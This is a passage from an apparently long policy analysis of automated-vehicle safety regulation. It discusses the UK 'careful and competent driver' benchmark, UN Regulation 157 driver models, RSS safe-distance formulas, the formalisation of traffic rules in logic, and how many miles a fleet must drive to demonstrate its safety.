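Two British agencies have already turned the benchmark into a tool for assessors. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicle types. According to the Department for Transport, they adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Officials will first use these competencies to consider applications for commercial pilots, and the department expects them to help with full authorisation later.

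The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping systems. It has defined the careful and competent driver more precisely, as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that level in several categories. This is a clever way to define the standard, because the CBR already has to decide who is good enough. The standard is also higher than most people would guess from the words "careful and competent".

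An examiner can notice faults that are hard to write into a rule. A car that keeps the legal gap may still brake late at every junction, hesitate on roundabouts or pass so close to cyclists that they wobble. An experienced examiner would probably notice all of these faults within an hour, and could mark the car down without knowing whether a camera, a map or the planning software caused them.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Suppose that an ADS makes a serious mistake at random once every 1,000 kilometres on average, which would be a dreadful record. A 50-kilometre test drive would have only about a 5% chance of including one, and examiners would have to ride for about 3,000 kilometres to have a 95% chance. An ordinary driving test can be much shorter because a person who handles 20 junctions well can usually handle the next one. Examiners can also assume that a person can tell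 a pedestrian from a shadow, an assumption that failed for the automated system in the Uber crash in Arizona.

The remedy is to let examiners judge more than a single drive. They could also mark simulated drives and track tests that engineers had made deliberately difficult, and the British plan allows both kinds of evidence. But the results would depend on the choice of scenarios and the quality of the simulator, which a safety case covers. So an examiner's assessment works best as an addition to process regulation, and Britain will use both.

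### Turning the careful driver into equations

A regulator sometimes needs to decide whether a careful person would have avoided a particular crash. UN Regulation No. 157 provides reference driver models for this, which are sets of equations for a human driver's reaction and braking. An annex applies them to three motorway situations: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, the annex classes it as preventable, and the ADS should avoid it too.

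The regulation offers two models as guidance. The careful-driver model reacts late and then brakes fully, while the fuzzy safety model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, can brake gently in advance. The table uses United Nations figures to show how each model responds to a cut-in.

| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts to respond | The other vehicle's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane | The other vehicle is moving sideways on a course that could lead to a collision |
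| Delay before braking | 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds to begin braking | 0.75 seconds |
| Braking | Full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared, reached in 0.6 seconds | Up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution, rising to 6 as the danger grows |

The driver in the careful-driver model ignores the first 0.375 metres of another vehicle's sideways movement because vehicles normally wander that far within their lanes. The driver also treats a cut-in as dangerous only when the time to collision is below two seconds.

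The fuzzy model calculates two distances instead of one. If v is the closing speed in metres per second and the automated vehicle has not yet changed speed, the formulas for immediate danger are

safe distance = v × 0.75 + v²/(2 × 4)

unsafe distance = v × 0.75 + v²/(2 × 6)

Above the safe distance, comfortable braking is enough to prevent a collision. Below the unsafe distance, even the model's hardest braking cannot prevent one. Between the two, the model assigns a danger score that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared plus twice the score. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the safe distance is 20 metres and the unsafe distance is 15.8 metres. A gap of 18 metres then gives a score of 0.48 and braking of almost 5 metres per second squared.

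A second score makes the model brake earlier. It allows for the chance that the other vehicle will brake hard, so it depends on both vehicles' speeds, not just the difference between them. For a car at 90 km/h behind one at 54 km/h, gentle braking starts at a gap of about 85 metres and reaches the comfortable maximum at about 57 metres.

### One cut-in, two answers

Suppose an automated car is doing 90 km/h (25 metres per second) and a car in the next lane is doing 54 km/h (15 metres per second). When the slower car is 23 metres ahead, it starts to drift towards the automated car's lane at 0.75 metres per second. Half a second later, it has moved 0.375 metres sideways and the gap has shrunk to 18 metres.

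In the careful-driver model, the driver takes 1.15 seconds from this point to judge the risk and begin braking, and the gap shrinks by another 11.5 metres. The driver needs 5.5 metres more while the brakes build up to full force, then 3.9 metres to match the other car's speed. That makes 21 metres, but only 18 are available. The driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 24 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable under the model.

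The fuzzy safety model classes the same crash as preventable, although its strongest braking is weaker than the careful driver's. Its reaction time starts half a second earlier, when the sideways movement begins, and includes no extra time for judging the risk. When braking starts, the gap is still 15.5 metres. Even if the model never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, it would need only 14.1 metres, and it would brake harder as the gap closed.

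At these speeds, and with this sideways movement, the models disagree for every gap between about 17 and 21 metres, measured when the careful driver first notices the cut-in. Much of the disagreement comes from the careful driver's 0.4 seconds for judging the risk. Without that time, the careful driver would need 17 metres and would also avoid the crash at 18.

The Joint Research Centre's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared four models: the two in the regulation at the time, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the centre's own fuzzy model. The first three either do nothing or brake fully. The researchers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of crashes classed as unpreventable. They then checked the classifications against real traffic data, because if a driver avoided a crash that a model classed as unpreventable,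 the model must be wrong. The fuzzy model did best. Its developers ran the comparison, but their explanation is convincing, because good drivers do ease off when a car beside them starts to drift. The regulation's drafters later adopted the fuzzy model.

The cut-in simulations by Alms and colleagues give a rough idea of how often such models differ. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the crash rates of the careful-driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety were 20 percentage points apart, so their outcomes must have differed in at least a fifth of the cases. The share in ordinary traffic would be much lower, but extreme manoeuvres are the cases for which a regulator needs a reference driver.

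### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has compared its system with a modelled driver who is always attentive. The method is to put the modelled driver in the vehicle's place in a dangerous situation and calculate whether a crash would follow. The Department for Transport mentions one operator's comparison with an "ideal human driver", who never gets distracted or tired, and thinks this driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

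The British standard is a harder test than the better-known crash comparisons. Waymo's published study of 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. But that human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose human drivers as a group would have 100 crashes over some distance, and attentive drivers only 30. A system with 40 crashes would be much safer than the average but would fail the British standard, while one with 15 would pass both tests.

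Even very careful people look away at times, so an always-attentive driver is hypothetical. The model also has to include a reaction time, and the cut-in example shows that a few tenths of a second can matter a great deal.

### Is the standard too vague?

Some respondents to the government's call for evidence argued that "careful and competent" means different things to different people. According to the Department for Transport's *Summary of responses and next steps* (2026), they said that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and so none for careful driving. The industry body techUK adds that no single metric will work for every automated vehicle in every operational design domain, and would let manufacturers define and demonstrate the standard through the UN rules.

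Supporters can reply that the same vagueness already applies to human drivers. In Kaplow's terms the benchmark is a standard, which suits rarer situations, and the Highway Code has rules for many of the common ones. But drivers face a court only after something has gone wrong, while a manufacturer needs to know what will pass before it spends years on development. The cut-in example strengthens the objection, because two official versions of the same careful driver led to opposite answers.

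Assessors could measure how vague a human-driver benchmark is by having several examiners independently mark the same recorded drives. The examiners' level of agreement would show whether the benchmark was usable, and where they disagreed would show which situations needed a more exact rule.

### Is it too low for a machine?

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents believes that the standard of a careful and competent human driver should be "a floor, not a ceiling". In its *Automated vehicles: safety principles statement* (2025), it points out that even careful drivers have momentary lapses, while an automated system can watch in every direction all the time. Other respondents noted that courts accept 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. At 60 km/h, a system that responds in half a second travels 18 metres less before responding than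 a driver who takes 1.6 seconds. A regulator that held the system only to the human response time would excuse it for hitting someone it could easily have avoided.

Public opinion also favours a higher standard. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a survey by the British consultancy DG Cities, 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle and to about three in four for a much safer one. Only 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe.

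The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that are already safer than the average driver. The Law Commissions cite a RAND Corporation study in which Kalra and Groves compared admitting automated vehicles when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In their model, early admission saved many more lives over 15 years. But that result supports using the average driver as the benchmark, and Britain's benchmark, the careful and competent driver, is already stricter. Anyone who uses the study to argue against a higher standard therefore has to explain why the same reasoning does not justify a lower one.

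A better reply is to keep the human benchmark as the floor and add a duty to do better where practicable. Regulation No. 157 already partly does this. It states that an ADS may prevent some crashes that a human could not, and it requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. British workplace law has a duty of this kind, much like the Australian one. Under such a duty, a manufacturer whose system can respond in half a second would have to use that ability, even though the law would excuse a human driver for taking longer.

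### Errors that no human makes

Automated vehicles can fail in ways that an examiner who learned the job by testing people may not think to look for. The Law Commissions worried that a lane keeping system might drive over a casualty lying on the road, or fail to tell a pile of leaves from a fallen tree. Such errors clearly fall short of the benchmark, since a careful person wouldn't make them. But neither of the UN driver models includes them, because both assume that the driver recognises the vehicle ahead.

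The errors can also repeat. A driver who misreads a junction endangers the people at that junction, but a fault in a software version may cause every vehicle running it to make the same mistake each time it passes. Several respondents to the call for evidence warned that this might make automated vehicles consistently wrong in certain situations.

Regulators can add tests for known weaknesses of machines, such as partly hidden pedestrians, dirty sensors and unusual objects. The ninth British principle, on staying within the system's limits, is a start. Respondents also suggested including the ability to detect vehicle faults and to learn across the fleet, but the department left these to other parts of the regulatory system. This is reasonable if those parts cover them, but it means that a careful human driver is an incomplete model for an automated vehicle.

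### The British proposal for the UN guidance

The new UN regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark but does not specify how to make the comparison. On 31 May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text for the guidance document, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver model, an assessment of behaviour or another approach.

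This would let Britain keep its examiner-style principles without its approvals conflicting with those of countries that prefer equations. Manufacturers would also not have to invent a mathematical model of a driver for every situation in a city centre, where no agreed model exists.

A manufacturer might choose whichever approach makes its vehicle look better. If its system brakes late, it could rely on the careful-driver model, under which the crash in the cut-in example would be excusable. A manufacturer whose system drives smoothly but handles emergencies badly might prefer a behavioural assessment based mostly on ordinary journeys. An authority could prevent this by asking for both kinds of evidence wherever a suitable model exists, since examiners mainly see ordinary driving and the models cover only the last few seconds before a collision.

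## Whether judgement in uncertain situations can be written as a formula

A careful and competent driver keeps a "sufficient" distance and an "appropriate" speed, and traffic law uses the same imprecise words. Supporters of fixed rules think lawmakers can replace many of these words with numbers. Supporters of the other positions would leave more of the judgement to the manufacturer, an auditor or an examiner. Both sides can test their views on a formula that engineers wrote to replace such words with numbers.

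### The safe-distance formula

Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary, based its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model on the legal duty to take reasonable care (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). Nobody could drive while preparing for everything other people might do, so drivers prepare for the worst behaviour they can reasonably expect, which RSS expresses in numbers.

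The first of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind. The formula for it needs six quantities:

- v, the speed of the following car
- u, the speed of the car ahead
- r, the following car's response time
- g, the most it might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- a, the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead.

Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as expected, at the moment when the following car is speeding up. During its response time the following car travels v × r + ½ × g × r², and its speed rises to v + g × r. It then needs (v + g × r)²/2b to stop. The car ahead travels u²/2a before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

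safe distance = v × r + ½ × g × r² + (v + g × r)²/2b − u²/2a

If the formula gives a negative result, the required distance is zero. With equal speeds and no acceleration, it is the same as the braking formula from the first section.

In one example, two cars are travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), and the one ahead could brake at 8 metres per second squared. The following car takes one second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. It would travel 17.7 metres while responding and 43.6 metres while braking. The car ahead would travel 17.4 metres before stopping, so the safe distance is about 44 metres. If the following car instead responds in half a second and brakes at 6, the safe distance is about 17 metres. UN Regulation No. 157 requires 26.7 metres in both cases.

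If the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the following car to brake at b or harder, starting after its response time, until the gap is safe again. This rules out a rear-end collision, because the gap must shrink to the safe distance before the cars can touch, and the safe distance is defined to leave enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems.

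The proof assumes that the following car detects the car ahead and that the car ahead brakes no harder than a. A driver who cuts in can also instantly remove the safe distance, and cars using RSS still crashed in some of the extreme cut-ins that Alms and colleagues simulated.

### Who chooses the numbers

The formula accounts for the physics, so the remaining dispute is about which inputs to use. The table gives the safe distance at 60 km/h for the two cars above under different assumptions about the car ahead.

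| Hardest braking expected of the car ahead | Slow car (1 s response, brakes at 4 m/s²) | Quick car (0.5 s response, brakes at 6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 38 m | 11 m |
| 8 m/s² | 44 m | 17 m |
| 10 m/s² | 47 m | 21 m |
| It stops instantly | 61 m | 35 m |

Changing the assumption from 6 to 10 adds about 9 metres for either car. The two cars differ by about 27 metres in every row because of properties that engineers can measure, some of which the manufacturer controls. If the slow car's software never let it accelerate while responding, its distance would fall from 44 metres to 34.

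Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in the formula, because they determine what a driver may assume about other people. The regulator could sensibly fix the expected braking of the car ahead, while each manufacturer proves its vehicles' response time and braking. The law would then contain a formula and one number, and each vehicle's following distance would depend on how quickly it responds and how hard it brakes. Judgement about following another car can therefore mostly be written as a formula.

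The regulator would still need a good way to choose its number, and measuring ordinary traffic is not enough. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) took limits of this kind from almost three hours of drone recordings at a university campus in Aachen. They set the braking limit at the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead in 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, which was about 2 metres per second squared. But emergency stops are rare, and the recordings evidently didn't include one. Relying on this limit, the quick car could follow about one metre behind the vehicle ahead.

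*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes that the regulator first decide how often per hour of driving a vehicle may meet behaviour outside the assumed range. Analysts then find the range that matches that rate. This is better than taking the maximum from a short recording, because it makes the tolerance for rare events explicit. But somebody still has to choose the rate. Even at one such encounter in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have one a day on average.

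### Assumptions without values

The engineers' organisation IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions a manufacturer has to make but leaves their values open. When one vehicle follows another, the manufacturer must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it must assume limits on walking speed, response time and how quickly the person changes direction. The standard also covers people and vehicles hidden behind a building or a bus.

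An assumption has to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". In slides from January 2022, the working group said it knew of only two such assumptions in existing regulation. One, from a German rule, was that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The other was the threshold of 5 metres per second squared above which Regulation No. 157 classes the system's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre. The slides also show why the group might have hesitated to fix values. The published pedestrian speeds they list range from an average walking speed of 1.5 metres per second to a maximum running speed of 12.4, about as fast as the world's best sprinters.

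IEEE has since added a guide to finding suitable values, and an amendment that covers more situations and road users. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the original standard relies on regulators or manufacturers to refine the assumptions further. The list of assumptions helps an auditor reading a safety case spot a missing one, but not judge whether their values are good enough.

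It also does not ensure that two complying vehicles are safe together, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) observes. Suppose the quick car's manufacturer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, so the car follows 11 metres behind another manufacturer's vehicle, which then brakes at 8. In the worst case that the formula allows for, the quick car hits it at almost 30 km/h. Both manufacturers followed the standard by stating an assumption, but the assumptions did not match. This is probably the best argument for having a public authority set at least the maximum braking that manufacturers assume.

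### The proposal to put the formula into EU law

In 2021 the European Commission published draft rules for fully automated vehicles that required "sufficient space with the vehicle in front to avoid a collision" but did not specify a distance. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, proposed using the RSS formula to define the phrase. Both worked for Intel, so they had an interest in the answer, but their criticism of the draft's numbers is strong.

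The draft required a time to collision of at least four seconds between the automated vehicle and a vehicle approaching from behind at the end of a lane change. If the automated vehicle is doing 20 km/h and the other 50, that means a gap of 33 metres, about a third of a typical city block. But if both are doing 100 km/h, they are not closing on each other, so four seconds to collision requires no gap at all. The same fixed number is very strict in slow traffic and empty on a motorway. (The draft did have a separate one-second gap for the beginning of the manoeuvre.)

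Elli and Weast would make the threshold depend on speed. Where an automated vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, they would require a time to collision of at least

w/2b + r

where w is the oncoming car's speed, b its braking and r its driver's response time. At 30 km/h, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a response time of one second, this comes to 1.7 seconds, against four in the draft.

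They argue that this would spare the oncoming driver unwanted braking. But a car at 30 km/h covers only 14 metres in 1.7 seconds, so if the automated vehicle stalled halfway through the turn, the oncoming driver would have to brake at 6 metres per second squared to avoid it. Regulation No. 157 normally allows a lane change to make others brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. Using that limit in the formula raises the threshold to 2.4 seconds. The formula is therefore better than a fixed four seconds, but its result depends on how much braking one person may impose on another, which is a question of manners as well as physics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

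### A pedestrian behind a parked van

An automated car is approaching a van parked at the side of a street. A pedestrian might step out from behind the van, 15 metres ahead of the car. How fast may the car go?

To stop in time, the distance travelled during the response time plus the braking distance must be no more than the distance available, d:

v × r + v²/2b = d

Solving for the speed gives

v = √(b²r² + 2bd) − b × r

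With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the car can stop before reaching the pedestrian is 10.7 metres per second, or about 39 km/h. With braking of 4 metres per second squared, it is about 33 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, even with the stronger braking.

Several American states already require drivers by law to be able to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead", the stretch of road they can see to be clear. This case looks ideal for a formula, but the 15 metres describes only one moment. As the car gets closer to the van, somebody could step out ten metres ahead, then five, then two.

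| Distance to where a pedestrian may appear | Highest speed that allows a stop (0.5 s, 6 m/s²) | Time to drive 1 km at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 1 min 33 s |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 2 min |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 3 min 8 s |
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 6 min 4 s |

On a street lined with parked cars, the gaps between them are only a few metres apart, so a car that always allowed for a pedestrian two metres ahead could never speed up. It would take about six minutes to travel a kilometre, compared with 72 seconds at 50 km/h. With a one-second gap between moving cars, the lane's capacity would fall from about 2,340 vehicles an hour to about 960, by the same simple calculation used earlier for following gaps. Junctions limit traffic on most city streets more than the lanes do, so the delay probably matters more than the lost capacity. Drivers behind would also be tempted to overtake.

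Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same difficulty in other situations. If a car must allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed behind every building, it can never pull out of a side road. On a motorway, the car ahead could be hiding a stationary vehicle and swerve around it at the last moment. To stop in time from 108 km/h, a following car would need a gap of 45 metres even if it braked very hard and responded instantly, and people commonly drive much closer.

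RSS deals with this by defining some hidden dangers as unreasonable to expect. The car may assume that vehicles out of sight keep below a certain speed, and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not run into the road. If a pedestrian does, the car must brake as soon as it can detect the person, but it does not have to slow down beforehand. On residential streets, where pedestrians have priority, RSS sets stricter requirements for how the car drives around people it can detect.

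The formula is exact, but here its result depends almost entirely on the assumption about whether somebody will step out. 50 km/h is safe if nobody does, but even 15 km/h is too fast if somebody might at any moment. In the following example, plausible assumptions about the other driver changed the result by only 9 metres.

Courts also expect drivers to anticipate some hidden pedestrians. The Scottish court mentioned earlier held a driver liable for not slowing down beside a stationary school minibus. A regulator could turn that judgement into a rule by setting a lower speed near school buses, and could then add ice cream vans, playgrounds and football grounds at closing time. Each addition would be easy to write and many would be worthwhile. But the list would never be complete, and a careful driver can judge when to slow down without one.

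A better formula would include more of the information a driver uses, such as the car's distance from parked vehicles. If the car is a metre further from them, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second takes two-thirds of a second longer to reach its path. The formula could also include the chance that someone steps out, which is higher outside a school at four o'clock than at midnight. A manufacturer with a large fleet could estimate that chance better than any official. But to set a speed based on that chance, someone has to decide how many hours of delay are worth accepting to avoid one injury. Human drivers make this choice every day without stating it, but a ministry that put a figure into a regulation would have to defend it in public.

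### Traffic rules in formal logic

A distance formula covers only one of the hundreds of duties in a traffic code. Since at least 2015, researchers have been rewriting such codes in formal logic so that a computer can check whether a vehicle complies. Temporal logic, for example, adds terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so it can express the rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that some of these logics can also measure how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule.

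Some open-ended legal terms translate well into formulas because the law explains their purpose. The German traffic code generally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a study of an automated driver based on a language model, turns this into a condition on the two vehicles' speeds and braking, much as RSS does.

Other words have no such explanation. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the junction rules of the British Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. Rule 171 tells drivers at a stop sign to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". The vehicle can query the translated rules to check whether it may enter the junction, but somebody must first define a safe gap.

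Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how much of this translation a language model could do unaided. They took 20 rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate each into Prolog, a programming language that stores rules and answers questions from them. They compared three methods, and people checked the results.

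- From ordinary English, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, the model translated 12 of the 20 correctly.
- From a simplified, semi-controlled English, with the same number of examples, it managed 11.
- With no examples, but with instructions to identify who does what, describe the scene and only then write the code, it managed 15.

All three methods failed on three rules. One of these rules bans drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line. The model did not capture the link between the narrow lane and the ban, which a learner driver would see at once.

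The sample is small and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer models would probably translate more than 75% of the rules. But the score overstates how much judgement the model removed, because a faithful translation can leave vague phrases undefined. The 15 successes include a rule that allows overtaking if the driver keeps "a sufficient distance" from others, and another that allows crossing the line "only in exceptional cases". Zin and colleagues report that the model often produced a term such as "safe distance" with no number attached. Better translation can't supply that number, because it isn't in the law.

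Even rules with numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. In one experiment, Motional, which operates automated vehicles, and Kontrol, which makes software to check legal compliance, independently translated two Nevada traffic rules into code. Before they could code the rule that requires drivers to yield at junctions, the teams had to decide what counts as the area of conflict. If it is the whole junction, the yielding car must wait until the other car has left the junction, but if it is only the patch of road both cars will cross, the yielding car can enter much earlier.

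The other rule, which looked easy, requires drivers to signal for the last 100 feet (30 metres) before a turn in business and residential districts, and for the last 300 feet (91 metres) elsewhere. Kontrol kept closely to the text. Motional considered the rule's purpose and added a maximum signalling distance, because a car that signals for a kilometre confuses people. Both readings are reasonable, but a car could comply with one and break the other. The rule is also impossible to obey on a block shorter than the required distance.

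### When two rules conflict

A delivery van has broken down on a two-lane road, and the lane is too narrow to pass it without crossing the solid white line. A human driver would wait for a gap in oncoming traffic and go around, but a car that always obeyed the line would stay behind the van until a tow truck arrived.

Part of this problem is arithmetic. If the automated car needs 30 metres to get past the van at 20 km/h, it will be in the other lane for 5.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 80 km/h covers 120 metres in that time, so the automated car has to see considerably further than that. It is harder to decide whether the automated car may cross into the other lane at all.

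One method is to rank the rules. Motional does this in its "rulebook", and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method of the same kind. "Lexicographic" means the ranking works like alphabetical order. The planner first finds the paths that break the most important rule least, and uses the second rule only to choose between paths that tie on the first.

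A strict ranking handles safety well, since avoiding a collision should come before almost everything else, but it handles the van badly. If staying behind the line ranks above making progress, the car never passes the van. If progress ranks higher, the car will also cross the line to get past a driver waiting to turn left, which one of the German court rules forbids.

The alternative is to weigh the rules against each other by assigning a penalty C to crossing the line and a penalty c to each second of waiting. The car should then cross when it expects to wait longer than C/c seconds. If C is 60 and c is 1, it crosses for a van that will be there for more than a minute and waits for the left-turning driver, who will probably be gone sooner. This comes closer to what people do. But the car has to predict how long the obstacle will stay, and someone has to choose the penalties. A taxi company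 might prefer a lower penalty for crossing than a cyclist coming the other way would.

Lawmakers could instead write the exception themselves, for example by allowing a car to cross the line to pass an immobile vehicle when the other lane is clear. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), another survey, describes logics designed to let a specific exception override a general rule. For a common case like the broken-down van, a written exception is better than a private weighting because other road users can read it, but nobody will have written one for unusual combinations of circumstances. Zin and colleagues found that their translated rules captured many exceptions introduced by "unless" but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules should prevail.

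Rules that look unrelated can also conflict. Nevada limits travel in a centre turn lane to 200 feet before a left turn. Outside business and residential districts, it also requires drivers to signal for 300 feet before turning. If entering the lane counts as a separate manoeuvre, no driver can comply with both rules. Human drivers have been able to ignore the conflict because no police officer measures these distances, but software engineers have to decide what the vehicle will do.

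### The case for a full definition of good driving

Because of these difficulties, some engineers argue for specifying driving behaviour more fully. A human driver can settle a conflict on the spot, but an automated driving system follows decisions that its makers took earlier, whether they wrote a rule or trained a model. Where the law doesn't settle the conflict, each company chooses its own answer, and the public may learn of the choice only after a crash. A full public definition of good driving would make automated vehicles more predictable. It would also let a city ask for more deference to pedestrians near its schools, and give every manufacturer the same target.

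Traffic law is the natural starting point, but it is not a full definition, and better drafting would only partly fix that. Many rules require judgement, and the code seldom specifies which rule takes priority when two conflict. Some rules also depend on an idea of safety that they do not define, such as Nevada's requirement that a driver entering a highway yield until it is possible to proceed "with reasonable safety". What is reasonably safe depends partly on the vehicle, as the two cars in the RSS example showed, although many people would say that everybody on the road should follow the same rules.

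A full definition would also have political effects. Drivers often give pedestrians less priority than the law does. If automated cars followed the law exactly, pedestrians would gain priority and might learn to step out confidently in front of them. If engineers copied present habits instead, motorists' current advantage would be built into every vehicle's software and become harder to change. Both choices affect people who will never ride in the vehicles, so manufacturers alone should not decide. This supports a public forum where officials, companies and other road users agree on interpretations. The British and Scottish Law Commissions have recommended a forum for developers and government.

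The argument is convincing about who should decide, but less convincing about whether a definition can be complete. A definition that covered every situation would run into the problem of the ice cream van, and a hard rule for a case that its drafters misunderstood could produce worse driving than no rule. A more realistic aim is to publish the values and priorities that come up daily, such as how hard to expect the car ahead to brake, how fast to pass parked cars at a given distance, and when to cross a solid line. Manufacturers could then explain in the safety case the choices they made for other situations.

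### Formulas for learned driving systems

Many newer driving systems learn from examples of driving and may have no setting for the following distance. A regulator can still apply a formula to them, because RSS limits what the vehicle does, however its software makes decisions. An inspector with a record of speeds, distances and braking can calculate whether the gap was ever unsafe and whether the vehicle then braked as required, without examining the model.

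Engineers can also apply the formula while the vehicle is driving. The model proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate, simpler program checks it before the vehicle acts. In *SanDRA*, a language model suggests actions, and a checker compares them with German traffic rules written in logic. *SanDRA* keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

Translating rules for such systems can accidentally change what the law allows. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into logic for a learned driving system, and instructs the model to keep obligations and prohibitions but ignore anything a driver "may" do. This simplifies the logic, but several of the German rules on the solid line are permissions, including one that lets drivers cross a line marking the edge of the carriageway. A checker without these permissions could reject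 a lawful way around an obstacle.

A checker also needs accurate data on the position of every object, and IEEE 2846 expressly excludes perception errors. A checker that uses the same cameras and software as the model will miss the same pedestrian. Separate sensors reduce this risk but cost more, and they create a new problem when their readings conflict with the model's. A distance rule that applied to every object, however the system classified it, would have required the Uber vehicle in Arizona to brake for the pedestrian it failed to recognise, but it would also make a car brake hard for a plastic bag.

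## Whether safety outcomes can be measured in time to act

With an outcome standard, nobody has to write a formula for passing a parked van, but the regulator has to find out whether the vehicles are safe enough, ideally before they have hurt many people. Serious crashes are rare per mile driven, so finding out can take a great deal of driving.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate is R per mile, the chance of this happening is about e^(−R × n), which falls to 5% when R × n is about 3. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than

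3/n

The US traffic death rate has been roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its rate is no higher than 1.2, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million.

This argument comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study. The table gives some of the study's results, based on American figures for 2013.

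| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes that the fleet is 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. Smaller improvements are harder to tell from luck, so for a fleet only 5% better, the distance for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Injury rates can be tested much sooner than death rates. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles for deaths, but only two months to cover the 3.9 million for injuries.

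Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their vehicles safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years. Google's project became Waymo, which reports on its *Safety Impact* page that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo now adds more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 250 million miles takes 14 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

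The growth of the fleet has therefore weakened the argument more for injuries than for deaths. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2025 and died when another car hit the motorcycle. But Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. It also drove all these miles after its driverless cars were on public roads, so the results could not have informed the original decision to allow the cars.

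### Waymo's crash record

Researchers have compared Waymo with human drivers using several kinds of record. Waymo's own page relies on the crash reports that NHTSA requires. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same reports but made their own choice of which crashes to count. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims.

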